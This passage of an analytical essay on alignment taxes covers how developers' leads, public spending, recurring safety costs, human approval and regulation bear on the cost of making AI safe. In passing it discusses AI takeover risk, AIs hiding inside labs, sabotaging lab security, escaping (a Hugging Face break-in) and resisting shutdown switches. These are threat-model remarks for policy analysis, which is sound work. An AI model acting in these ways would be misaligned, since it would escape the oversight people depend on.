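| 12 months | 10 times | 15 times | 50 times |

These multiples are far above Leike's 10 percent because they apply to training, which happens once, and not to every customer request.

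The lead over open models may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Epoch AI's four-month figure also measures how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now, but a leader needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's present level. The average gap in Epoch AI's scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A rival that improved at the same pace would need about that long to gain those 8 points.

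The lead over other closed developers is shorter, however. Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which puts most of them in the top three rows of the table. A company that is level with its closest rival can't absorb any overhead without falling behind. It might still choose to, since in the model of a race between two teams, a leader with a friendly rival may be able to bear a tax larger than its lead.

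### Why a lead can be spent only once

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival and adopts an alignment method that needs 2.5 times the computation. The rival catches up. If both companies' effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, they then stay level. But the developer has no lead left to absorb another delay, so if its next model also needs a second safeguard that doubles the computation, it falls about three months behind.

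Overheads multiply when a developer combines methods, so the delays add up. If two methods each need 1.6 times the computation, combining them takes about 2.5 times as much (1.6 × 1.6), which uses up the whole four months.

Pauses use up a lead faster if they recur. If a four-month pause before one model brings the leader level with its rival, the same pause before each of the next two models leaves it eight months behind. To pause again without losing its place, the developer would first have to build a new lead by improving faster than its rival while still doing the alignment work. That may be harder than the first time, because a company that has lost its lead may also have lost customers, investors and staff.

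Slowing down barely shrinks a leader's lead if its rival is advancing mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, because the rival then slows down too. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes on how a responsible AI company should act, makes this point about US companies and China. The argument holds only while the rival depends on the leader, and a leader with such poor security would struggle to build much of a lead.

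### How much time alignment might need

These leads can be compared with Yudkowsky's estimate that building an aligned system takes at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less.

| Time the reckless project takes | Lead the careful project needs |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 years or more | 2 years |

A four-month lead over open-weight models is enough only if the reckless project takes eight months or less. Eight months is roughly the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so if a project means one new generation of a model, the lead might just about cover the estimated extra time. But Yudkowsky was writing about building advanced AI from start to finish, which would probably take years, and the lead would then be much too short.

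The research notes recommend that a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months use most of it on a single pause. The pause should begin once the company's AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, if they could be trusted. A month of delay at that stage allows much more alignment work than a month of delay now. For example, if AI made safety researchers ten times as productive, a three-month pause would produce the same amount of research as 30 months at today's pace.

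The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AI systems would need some of that time to build their successors safely. Waiting so long to pause is also dangerous, since the company has to train very capable systems before it stops to make sure they are aligned. According to the notes, a more useful pause is worth this risk, but the plan's most likely result may still be that misaligned AI takes over, because a year at most isn't enough to make the AI safe.

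Even after a successful pause, the leading company still has to deal with its rivals. If the resulting alignment method has a low alignment tax, the company can give it to them. If not, according to the notes, the company must stay ahead of them despite the tax, or have them stopped.

The notes also describe an option in which the leading company lets others overtake it. It would stop improving its models, put everything into safety research, and give the results to whichever company finished first. The size of its lead would then no longer limit how much it could spend on alignment. According to the notes, it is doubtful that any chief executive would agree to this. The plan would also achieve little if the winner found the resulting method too expensive to use.

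### Delay as a political choice

The amount of delay available also depends on what governments are willing to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario about this. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarizes its recommended plan and the alternatives, listed here from the most delay to the least:

| Plan | What happens | Delay available for alignment |
|---|---|---|
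| S | Governments shut down the development of superintelligence | indefinite, while the ban holds |
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | about ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects | as long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | little or none |

The figure for Plan C comes from the research notes, and the figure for Plan A comes from the scenario itself, in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, so it is evidence of how long a delay the project wants, not how long a delay governments would accept. Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were closer to Plan C, though the longest lasted only about six weeks.

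Plan A would allow a far larger tax than Plan C. A company with a six-month lead could not use a method that added five years of testing, but a ten-year delay would leave ample time for it.

Some people think even ten years is too short. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, and hopes that attempting it would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. One commenter on the scenario's announcement preferred heavy limits on the supply of computing hardware, which they thought might provide 15 to 30 years. Others object that superintelligence isn't close enough to justify any of these measures. How much delay people favor depends mostly on how hard they think alignment is and how soon they expect the danger.

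### What a society would pay

Economists have a method for estimating the value of avoiding a risk of death, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies it to AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

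This doesn't mean that a country should spend the whole amount, because the money might not remove the risk. Jones therefore builds a model with these main inputs:

- Without any spending, there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
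- The value of a life is $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

If the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

$$0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 0.5^{\,10s}$$

Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to live on, so at some point it's better to stop spending more. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

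The answer changes a lot with the inputs. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very small or the spending hardly reduced it.

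These figures appear to be too high, even if we accept Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The reason seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how much risk is removed, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

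Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the spending ten times as expensive. In Jones's equation, this has the same effect on the best choice as making the risk ten times smaller, so we can read the corrected answers from results already in the paper. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year is then right for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and 8.3 percent is right for a 5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, the best choice is to spend nothing, unless people give some weight to future generations. (Jones doesn't make this correction.)

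So the case for heavy spending depends on a higher risk than Jones's main example assumes. Many AI researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. If they are right and money can halve the risk, spending roughly 8 to 16 percent of GDP a year would be justified. Jones told Stanford's business school in January 2026 that he couldn't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026).

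Countries have accepted costs on this scale before. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. But people could see that the virus was killing others, and a society might be much less willing to pay before any AI catastrophe had happened.

Even 1 percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, enough for thousands of training runs at $100 million each. No single frontier company would spend that much on alignment. Jones notes that these companies' decisions have huge effects on everyone else, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

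The model concerns money, so it can't be used to work out how many years of delay a society should accept. A delay would instead make people wait for whatever benefits AI brings, including new medicines. In earlier work, Jones found that it can be worth taking fairly large risks to get AI if it reduces mortality. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might support spending 5 percent of GDP on safety but oppose a ten-year pause.

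### Alignment research done by AI

A very large tax may be affordable when an AI system's job is to do alignment research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that such a system doesn't have to win customers from less careful rivals, and that developers should share its results freely because everyone benefits from them. The tax therefore only has to be low enough that somebody can afford the research.

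Suppose a developer is building a new AI system, and the alignment research it needs would take computation worth 1 percent of the development budget. The developer has an aligned AI to do the research, but this AI has a performance tax of 1,000 percent, so it needs 11 times as much computation as an unaligned one. The research then costs

$$1\% \times (1 + 10) = 11\%$$

of the budget. The same tax would destroy a commercial product, but here it raises the total cost of the new system by only about a tenth.

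Leike also considers research that would need to be done only once because it finds a method that works for every future system. The tax then matters only if it pushes the total cost above what people can raise. To take an invented figure, if the research would cost $2 billion without a tax, a hundredfold increase would bring it to $200 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's US GDP. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

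This exception applies only if the research is a small part of the budget. If it takes up 20 percent, a 1,000 percent tax raises its cost to 220 percent of the original budget, so aligning the system costs more than twice as much as building it.

It also fails if the tax grows from one generation to the next. Each aligned system does the research for its successor, so if each generation is less efficient than the last, each round of research takes more computation. Suppose the research would always take 1 percent of the computing budget without a tax, but an aligned AI needs 3 times as much computation to do it in the first generation, 9 times in the second, and so on. The research would then take 3 percent of the budget in the first generation, 81 percent in the fourth, and 243 percent in the fifth.

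A developer may have enough money for an alignment tax but not enough time. Leike says that a time-to-deployment tax still matters for automated research, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress. A developer can often make up for an inefficient AI by running many copies at once, but this doesn't help with steps that depend on earlier results. If a month of such work takes 11 times as long, the developer needs ten extra months, which is more than a four-month lead provides.

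## Temporary and permanent costs

A lead over rivals or a special research budget can cover a temporary alignment tax, but not one that lasts as long as the systems run. A developer deciding whether to adopt a method with a high alignment tax therefore needs to know how that tax will change over time.

### How the required tax changes as AI improves

"Finding a solution" to alignment suggests that developers will one day be able to stop working on it, while "paying a safety tax" suggests that they will spend part of their resources on it forever. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, fits both ideas into one picture. For any dangerous technology, he asks how much safety *S* people need at each level of capability *C*. He measures both by the total investment so far, in dollars or researcher-months, so the required tax at each level is

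$$t(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

Some problems are "once-and-done". After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could keep using them in much larger buildings. For such problems, *S* eventually stops rising, so the tax shrinks towards zero as *C* grows. Computer security, by contrast, is an ongoing problem. New infrastructure keeps creating openings for attackers, so *S* keeps rising as *C* grows.

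Most problems are mixtures. Error-correcting codes let a receiver repair a garbled message, but they make every message slightly longer forever. Computer security never ends, but a particular hole often has a clean fix. We can describe a simple mixture with a one-off research cost *F* and a permanent share *m*:

$$t(C) = \frac{F}{C} + m$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers must spend $20 billion on safety research before they can safely invest more than $10 billion in capabilities, and that every system also needs safeguards worth 2 percent of capability spending. The tax is 202 percent when capability investment reaches $10 billion, 22 percent at $100 billion, and 4 percent at $1 trillion, and it never falls below 2 percent.

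Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to peak and then fall to a lower long-run level. A weak technology needs little safety work. Once a technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about it, so people only have to put resources into using it safely. In between, they also have to do safety research. The tax could also have several peaks, or never rise above its long-run level if safety research finishes early enough.

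### What makes a peak hard to get through

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax's peak matters most for coordination. If the required tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, developers should manage fairly easily. If safety needs 1,000 times as much investment as capabilities, hardly any developer will accept the tax alone, and nearly all of them will have to join an agreement.

A sudden peak in the alignment tax is harder to coordinate around than a gradual one. If the required tax rises from 10 to 50 percent while capability investment grows from $100 billion to $120 billion, safety investment has to rise from $10 billion to $60 billion, taking 71 percent of all new spending. If the same rise happened gradually, while capability investment grew to $400 billion, safety would take only 39 percent. A developer whose AI has just made a large jump in capability might have to put almost all its staff on safety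 for a while, and many of them would have no training in it.

The duration of the peak matters because people may be more willing to make a large safety investment if they expect to make it only once. A peak of a few weeks may be shorter than one company's lead over its competitors. If the peak lasts ten years, companies and governments will change hands, and each new leader will need persuading to keep investing.

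Cotton-Barratt guesses that the long-run level matters least of the four. It still matters because competition eventually has time to erode any practice that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. Christiano's criterion for a successful method is that the share of resources going to alignment should shrink to zero. This concerns only the long-run level, so a method could meet the criterion and still have a peak tax that no developer would accept.

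These curves assume that a system is either safe or unsafe, but safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk. The curves are close together for a problem that engineers understand well, but they may be far apart for AI. A developer that accepted a 10 percent tax might then not know whether it had reduced the chance of disaster to 1 percent or 30 percent. He also notes that his model leaves out serial time. If some safety work can start only once very capable systems exist, spending more money beforehand can't shorten that part of the peak.

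### When the peak might come

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman, meaning better than people at research and strategic planning, but not overwhelmingly so.

He expects a low tax for systems around human level because they have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base, or to secretly run a leading AI laboratory with all the computation it needs. They might hide inside an existing laboratory and influence its work, but the laboratory would be watching for this and would have far more physical power. The later Hugging Face break-in showed that limited escapes can happen, but it fell far short of a catastrophe.

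He expects the tax to fall again for strong superintelligence. He argues that somebody could surely build a mind that does a lot of useful and safe thinking. The first such minds may need heavy oversight, but later research should find designs that need less. Because moderately superhuman systems would be so dangerous, people would already have developed a lot of theory and practice for aligning them. Much of this should carry over, unless a new kind of AI makes it obsolete.

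The middle period is also when AI is most likely to speed up capability research much more than safety research, which would raise the required tax. Before then, both fields advance at roughly human speed. Afterwards, AI can probably automate any field, and the balance depends on where people choose to use computation. During the middle period, AI may be excellent at some kinds of research and poor at others. It may become good at capability research first, because that work has clearer metrics to aim for and good safety research may need more philosophical judgement.

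A commenter, Will Aldred, doubted that such judgement would arrive in time. He gave only a 30 or 40 percent chance that a superintelligence would, without special effort, be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic philosophical mistake. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1, the leading model at the time, had improved most on questions with clear right answers. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can test yet, such as whether a new AI would do something its users would find terrible. Developers could train this skill on small problems where they know the answer and the AI doesn't. That seems plausible, but it assumes that success on small problems carries over to systems much more capable than their testers.

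Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident" about where the peak lies. If he is right, the small taxes researchers have measured on current models come from before the peak and are weak evidence of how high it will be. He concludes that people should start the political work now so that they are ready to coordinate when the tax becomes high. AI might also help them coordinate if it makes negotiation easier before the peak.

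### One solution or new work for every generation

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers two kinds of alignment research: work that recurs with each generation of AI systems and work that ends with one lasting solution. These correspond roughly to ongoing and once-and-done problems.

Work for each generation can take up a smaller share of the budget as budgets grow. Suppose this work would take $10 million of computation per generation without a tax, and the first generation costs $1 billion to build. With the compounding tax from the earlier example (3 times the computation, then 9, then 27), the work costs $30 million, then $90 million, then $270 million. If budgets grow tenfold each time, its share of the budget falls from 3 percent to 0.9 percent and then 0.27 percent, even though the tax compounds.

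But budgets can't grow tenfold forever. If they stay at $100 billion from the third generation on, alignment work takes 2.4 percent of the budget in the fifth generation and 66 percent in the eighth. Fast growth in spending can therefore hide a compounding tax for several generations, and developers may discover it only when spending levels off.

A single solution to alignment would end the research, but using it may still cost money. If it made every AI system 30 percent more expensive to run, developers would bear that cost permanently. A method that scales indefinitely is therefore a one-time cost only if it is also cheap to use.

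### Why a small permanent cost can matter more than a delay

Suppose two equally large economies both rely on AI and reinvest part of their output. The first grows by 30 percent a year. The second uses a safeguard that takes a tenth of its output, and so grows by 27 percent. After 30 years the first economy is twice as large as the second, whose share of their combined output has fallen from a half to a third.

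Now suppose the careful economy instead stops growing for one year and then grows at 30 percent a year, like its rival. It stays one year behind, and its share stays at 43 percent.

| Years since the start | Share after a one-year delay | Share at 27 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 44% |
| 30 | 43% | 33% |
| 60 | 43% | 20% |

Slower growth looks better for the first 11 years. After that it is worse, and the slower economy falls about another month behind the faster one every year, without limit as long as both keep growing.

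The damage comes from reduced reinvestment. If a safeguard only reduced what people consumed each year, the economy could grow as fast as its rival. The careful economy can compensate by saving more. If it was reinvesting 30 percent of its output, raising this to a third would restore its growth to 30 percent but leave its people with less to live on. This stops working if the rival also saves more.

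No economy could grow at these rates for long, since 30 percent annual growth for a century would multiply output about 250 billion times. The gap stops widening once growth stops. But if growth stops because all the land, energy and minerals have owners, the faster economy may own most of them by then.

### Human approval

Requiring people to approve an AI's decisions is probably the clearest example of a cost that may never end. As the AI gets faster, this cost keeps growing relative to the task, because a person still takes as long to check each decision. In the earlier example, a one-minute check added 11 percent to the time needed for a nine-minute task, but about 1,100 percent once the AI was 100 times faster.

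Human approval may also become less useful. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes AI systems that think very quickly, exist in huge numbers, and have seen far more data about their own field than any person. Someone who deploys an AI system today often has to understand the field it works in, but he expects AI to take over that job too. A person approving the system's decisions would then have to slow it down enormously or approve decisions they don't understand.

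*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push people out of company and government decisions. A company that keeps strict human oversight would be at a large disadvantage to one that lets AI decide, and might go out of business. Governments face similar pressure from rival states in defence and economic planning. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because companies and governments hand over one decision after another when each handover helps them compete.

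Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if every AI does what its operator intends. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and a government funded by their taxes has good reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and are often less accountable to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on their paper, agrees with a similar point about culture. Ideas that stopped people from being productive have tended to die out, but they might not once AI does the work.

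Human approval therefore both catches misaligned AI and keeps people involved in running their institutions. A better alignment method could make approval unnecessary for catching misaligned AI, but it wouldn't keep people involved, and it might speed up their departure by making AI more trustworthy. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, wouldn't call the result a loss of control, because he excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. But he warns that handing it over makes any later misbehaviour more dangerous. For example, an AI can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it already does most of the security work.

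Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, or tax AI profits and use the money to subsidise work done by people. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it, perhaps by employing someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. If only some countries adopt the rule, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

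Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out people's resistance. People respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, and may organise against it before it arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He thinks the approach of advanced AI could cause a major social conflict that changes AI's course.

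This is a good reason to doubt that people would become irrelevant without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect that they could keep up an expensive safeguard indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while automated police would make protest less effective. A protest movement can also win a law in one country and then lose interest. Opponents of a permanent handover would have to keep winning in every major economy for as long as AI did the job better than people.

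### Keeping influence without approving every decision

People may be able to keep control at a much lower cost. An owner could tell an AI what to aim for and let it choose how. An aligned AI and an unaligned one might build the same factories and make the same trades, and differ only in who decides what to do with the proceeds. Keeping people alive and comfortable in the meantime would take a small part of a very large economy. The cost of approving individual decisions would be temporary, since people would bear it only until they could trust AI to act for them.

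This hope depends on the assumption, described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019), that people can match any strategy an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain long-run influence. If people must approve every step, the assumption is false, because they can't copy strategies that depend on speed.

Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, replied that the assumption conflicts with another of Christiano's goals, that AI should defer to its user. Dai argued that people misjudge what they want and can't copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand, so an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will lose ground to an AI with no user.

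Christiano answered that deference doesn't have to be so literal. He had in mind an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the AI free to reject a bad business plan. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier work had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano said the narrow versions were only steps in training, and that the AI that people deployed would learn from an even smarter AI.

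Even if Christiano was consistent, choosing between broad and narrow instructions involves a trade-off. Broad instructions take little human time but leave the owner heavily dependent on the AI having understood them, while narrow ones are easier to check but the owner has to give a great many. Reducing the permanent cost of approval therefore requires better alignment, as does a proposal by Kulveit and colleagues for AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with other AI.

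Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about how much an unaligned AI might gain by being more patient than people. Such an AI may care more about the distant future than people do, and so spend less on the present. Christiano thought this would give it only a one-time advantage. That would be true if people set aside some of their wealth for the future at the start and let it grow untouched. If they kept spending from it every year, it would keep growing more slowly than the AI's wealth, like the 27 percent economy. Wei Dai thought that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

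### Ways to sustain a lasting cost

Safe AI systems could lower the alignment tax for later ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hope that the first AI systems people rely on will improve their own alignment and wisdom, so that relying on them becomes safer over time. The first systems would only need to be good enough to start this process.

If alignment delays the first generation of AI by six months, and each generation halves the delay for the next, the delays never total more than a year. If each delay is 80 percent as long as the one before, they total at most two and a half years. If every delay is six months, the total grows without limit. A developer with a limited lead can therefore stay ahead through an endless series of delays, provided they shrink fast enough.

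This depends on the first systems being good enough, since a flawed AI might pass its flaws on to its successors. The first systems might also try their hardest and report that they can't find a safe way to build anything more capable. People would then have to stop at that level of capability, which would be a new and possibly permanent cost.

An agreement could spread the cost over all the competitors, but it has to last as long as the cost does. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 94 percent chance of surviving a three-year peak, a 55 percent chance of surviving 30 years, and a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. If the cost to growth is small, inspectors would have some time to catch a cheater, because a country that secretly went back to 30 percent growth would be only about 2 percent ahead of the others after a year. Catching it would not guarantee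 that they could enforce the agreement.

A coalition of careful developers or countries could also become so dominant that it could grow more slowly than everyone else without soon losing its lead. If it started with 90 percent of all output and grew at 27 percent a year while outsiders grew at 30 percent, it would keep its majority for about 94 years, or nearly 200 if it started with 99 percent. The earlier calculation gave only about 21 years for a 90 percent start because it took a tenth off the coalition's whole capacity each year, not just off its growth.

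Size therefore gives a coalition a lot of time but not permanent security. To be permanently secure, it would have to limit what outsiders could build, or own nearly everything worth having before they caught up. It would also have to prevent its own members from racing each other. A coalition that could do all this would be so powerful that outsiders would have good reason to fear what it might do.

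### Why Carlsmith doesn't require permanent safety

Carlsmith considers a standard of *permanent safety*, under which people would be safe from a loss of control forever. This might be because they knew how to build ever more capable AI safely while keeping up with their actual competitors, or because everyone had stopped building it. He admits that the word "solved" seems to imply this permanence, since it sounds strange to say that people solved a problem and later failed to handle it.

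He rejects the standard anyway. Trying to guarantee safety for all time seems to him to "grip too hard" and control the future too much. "It is not for us to solve the whole future," he writes. He would rather put later generations, or today's people a few years from now, in a position to get safe help from superintelligent AI with the problems they face.

It is reasonable not to require today's researchers to secure the future permanently. Nobody in 2026 can design safeguards for every AI that anyone will ever build, and a group that tried might use force. But this argument is weaker for disadvantages we can already foresee. If careful developers adopt a method that slows their growth by a tenth, each later generation inherits a smaller share of the world's resources, and superintelligent advice may help them less if they have little left to bargain with.

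A method could meet a more modest standard if its users could tolerate its alignment tax until they had help good enough to reduce it. People in the economy growing at 27 percent would have decades to find that help. Developers who required a person to approve every decision might have only a few years, because their disadvantage would grow every time their rivals' AI got faster.

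## Regulation as a substitute for a low tax

A law that makes every rival bear the same alignment tax can raise *W*, the most that developers are willing to bear.

The laws on the books at the end of 2026 do little of this. They mainly make developers write down how they handle dangerous AI, and some let outsiders check.

### How a fine changes the choice

Suppose two AI companies would each earn $5 billion a year if neither used a certain alignment method. (All the numbers here are invented.) The method costs its user $1 billion a year. If only one company uses it, customers worth another $2 billion a year move to the other company, whose product is cheaper or faster. Each company that skips the method adds to the risk of a disaster, which costs both companies an expected $1 billion a year.

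| | B uses the method | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the method** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A skips it** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Each company gains $2 billion by skipping the method, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and end up with $3 billion each, although they would have $4 billion each if both used it.

Now suppose a law requires the method. A regulator catches a company that skips it with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*. If *c* is the cost of the method, *b* the value of the customers who move, and *h* the expected harm that a company does to itself by skipping, then using the method is the better choice when

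$$pF > c + b - h$$

The fine has to exceed $2 billion if the regulator always catches offenders, and $8 billion if it catches one in four. A fine equal to the method's $1 billion cost is too small even when detection is certain, because a company that evades the rule also wins its rival's customers. When the fine is large enough, neither company pays it, and both are $1 billion a year better off than without the law.

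### What the rule has to get right

The example works only if the law covers both companies. If it covers only A, then A uses the method and gets $1 billion, less than before the law, while B skips the method and gets $6 billion. The law then moves business to the company with the unaligned system.

Lawmakers usually decide whom to cover by size. New York's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed computation threshold covers less over time because algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁶ in about two years, and after that developers can reach it without crossing the threshold. At Ho's best guess of a factor of ten each year,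 this takes one year.

The rule also has to require something an inspector can check, either a method or a result. "Align your models" would not work as a rule, because a company and a regulator would have no clear way to settle whether the company had complied. The rule also has to cover models that a company uses only internally, since a loss of control could start with one of them.

Fines also have a practical limit, because a company can't pay more than everything it owns. A regulator that rarely catches offenders may therefore be unable to set a fine high enough to deter them. It could instead catch more of them, or threaten a different penalty, such as removing the product from the market.

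Finally, the rule has to take effect before the dangerous systems exist. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026 that takes effect in January 2028. If effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, it will grow more than fiftyfold over that period.

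### Standards, liability, licences and subsidies

In the two-company example, the government mandates a standard. It names a method or a result and punishes companies that fall short. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two such proposals before the US Congress. The SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing and verification of models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain technically able to shut their systems down. An inspector can test an off switch on today's models fairly easily, though the test would mean less for a system capable enough to resist being switched off.

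Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. The government doesn't need to know which alignment method works, because each developer has a reason to find out. But a developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose skipping a method creates a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, ten times the cost of the method in the example. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $500 million a year, less than the $2 billion it gains by skipping the method. A real loss of control might also leave no working courts to enforce liability.

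Liability is better suited to accidents that a company can survive, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Two pending bills in Crowell & Moring's survey, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, however, give private citizens no new right to sue.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas otherwise the regulator would have to show that it was dangerous. Evasion is also easier to spot, because a frontier training run needs a very large data centre. But every applicant has to wait, which is a time-to-deployment tax, and a strict licensing rule amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to show that a system is safe.

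No US bill in Crowell & Moring's survey would create a full licensing system, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes close by pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead let developers proceed unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk", in which case the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

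Governments can also reward alignment. Developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while society bears much of the harm, so Eyal and Arbel propose four tax measures in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025): credits for safety research, credits for people who buy safe AI products, rising penalties for companies that don't comply, and public research on AI safety funded by those penalties.

The two-company example shows why they might want more than one. If a tax credit repaid the whole $1 billion cost of the method, each company would still gain $1 billion by skipping it, because the careful company would still lose customers. A credit for buyers would reduce that loss. If it kept every customer from leaving, *b* would be zero, and a company would gain nothing by skipping the method even if it paid for the method itself. With both credits, each company would be $1 billion better off using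 the method, so the law wouldn't need a fine.

Somebody has to decide which spending counts, though. A company that pays people to rate its chatbot's answers could claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. A summary on Arbel's website calls this "safety-washing" and suggests that the tax authority require detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks, but researchers lack good benchmarks for alignment. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* also raises the possibility that helping a careful developer makes its rivals take bigger risks to keep up.

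A government could combine credits and fines by repaying the cost of the method and using a smaller fine to offset what a company would gain from the customers it won by cheating. If the chance of detection is one in four, the necessary fine falls from $8 billion to $4 billion.

### Can a regulator require what nobody can verify?

Researchers can't yet verify that a very capable system is aligned, and a regulator has no special way of finding out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint lists duties, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, but the most important ones depend on prerequisites it doesn't state.

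A regulator can still reduce the danger with rules that don't require proof that a system is aligned. It can require a person to approve certain actions, and then inspect the records of those approvals. It can forbid training above some size, and look for the data centres that such training would need. It can also require a company to wait six months before using a new model to build the next one. These rules are crude and some of them would be very expensive, but an inspector could tell whether a company had followed them.

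Methods with a low alignment tax are not always easy to check. A six-month wait is easy to check but has a high tax. A training technique that gives a model better motives with almost no tax might be impossible to check from outside, because the finished model would behave the same way in tests with or without it. A government that wanted to act before researchers had good tests would be left mostly with high-tax methods.

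Companies will also look for the cheapest way to satisfy an inspector, such as paying people to approve decisions without reviewing them. This is a good reason to distrust any single required measure. The same problem exists in tax law and food safety, where inspectors can still catch a lot of cheating. With AI, however, one undetected failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Large companies and old rules

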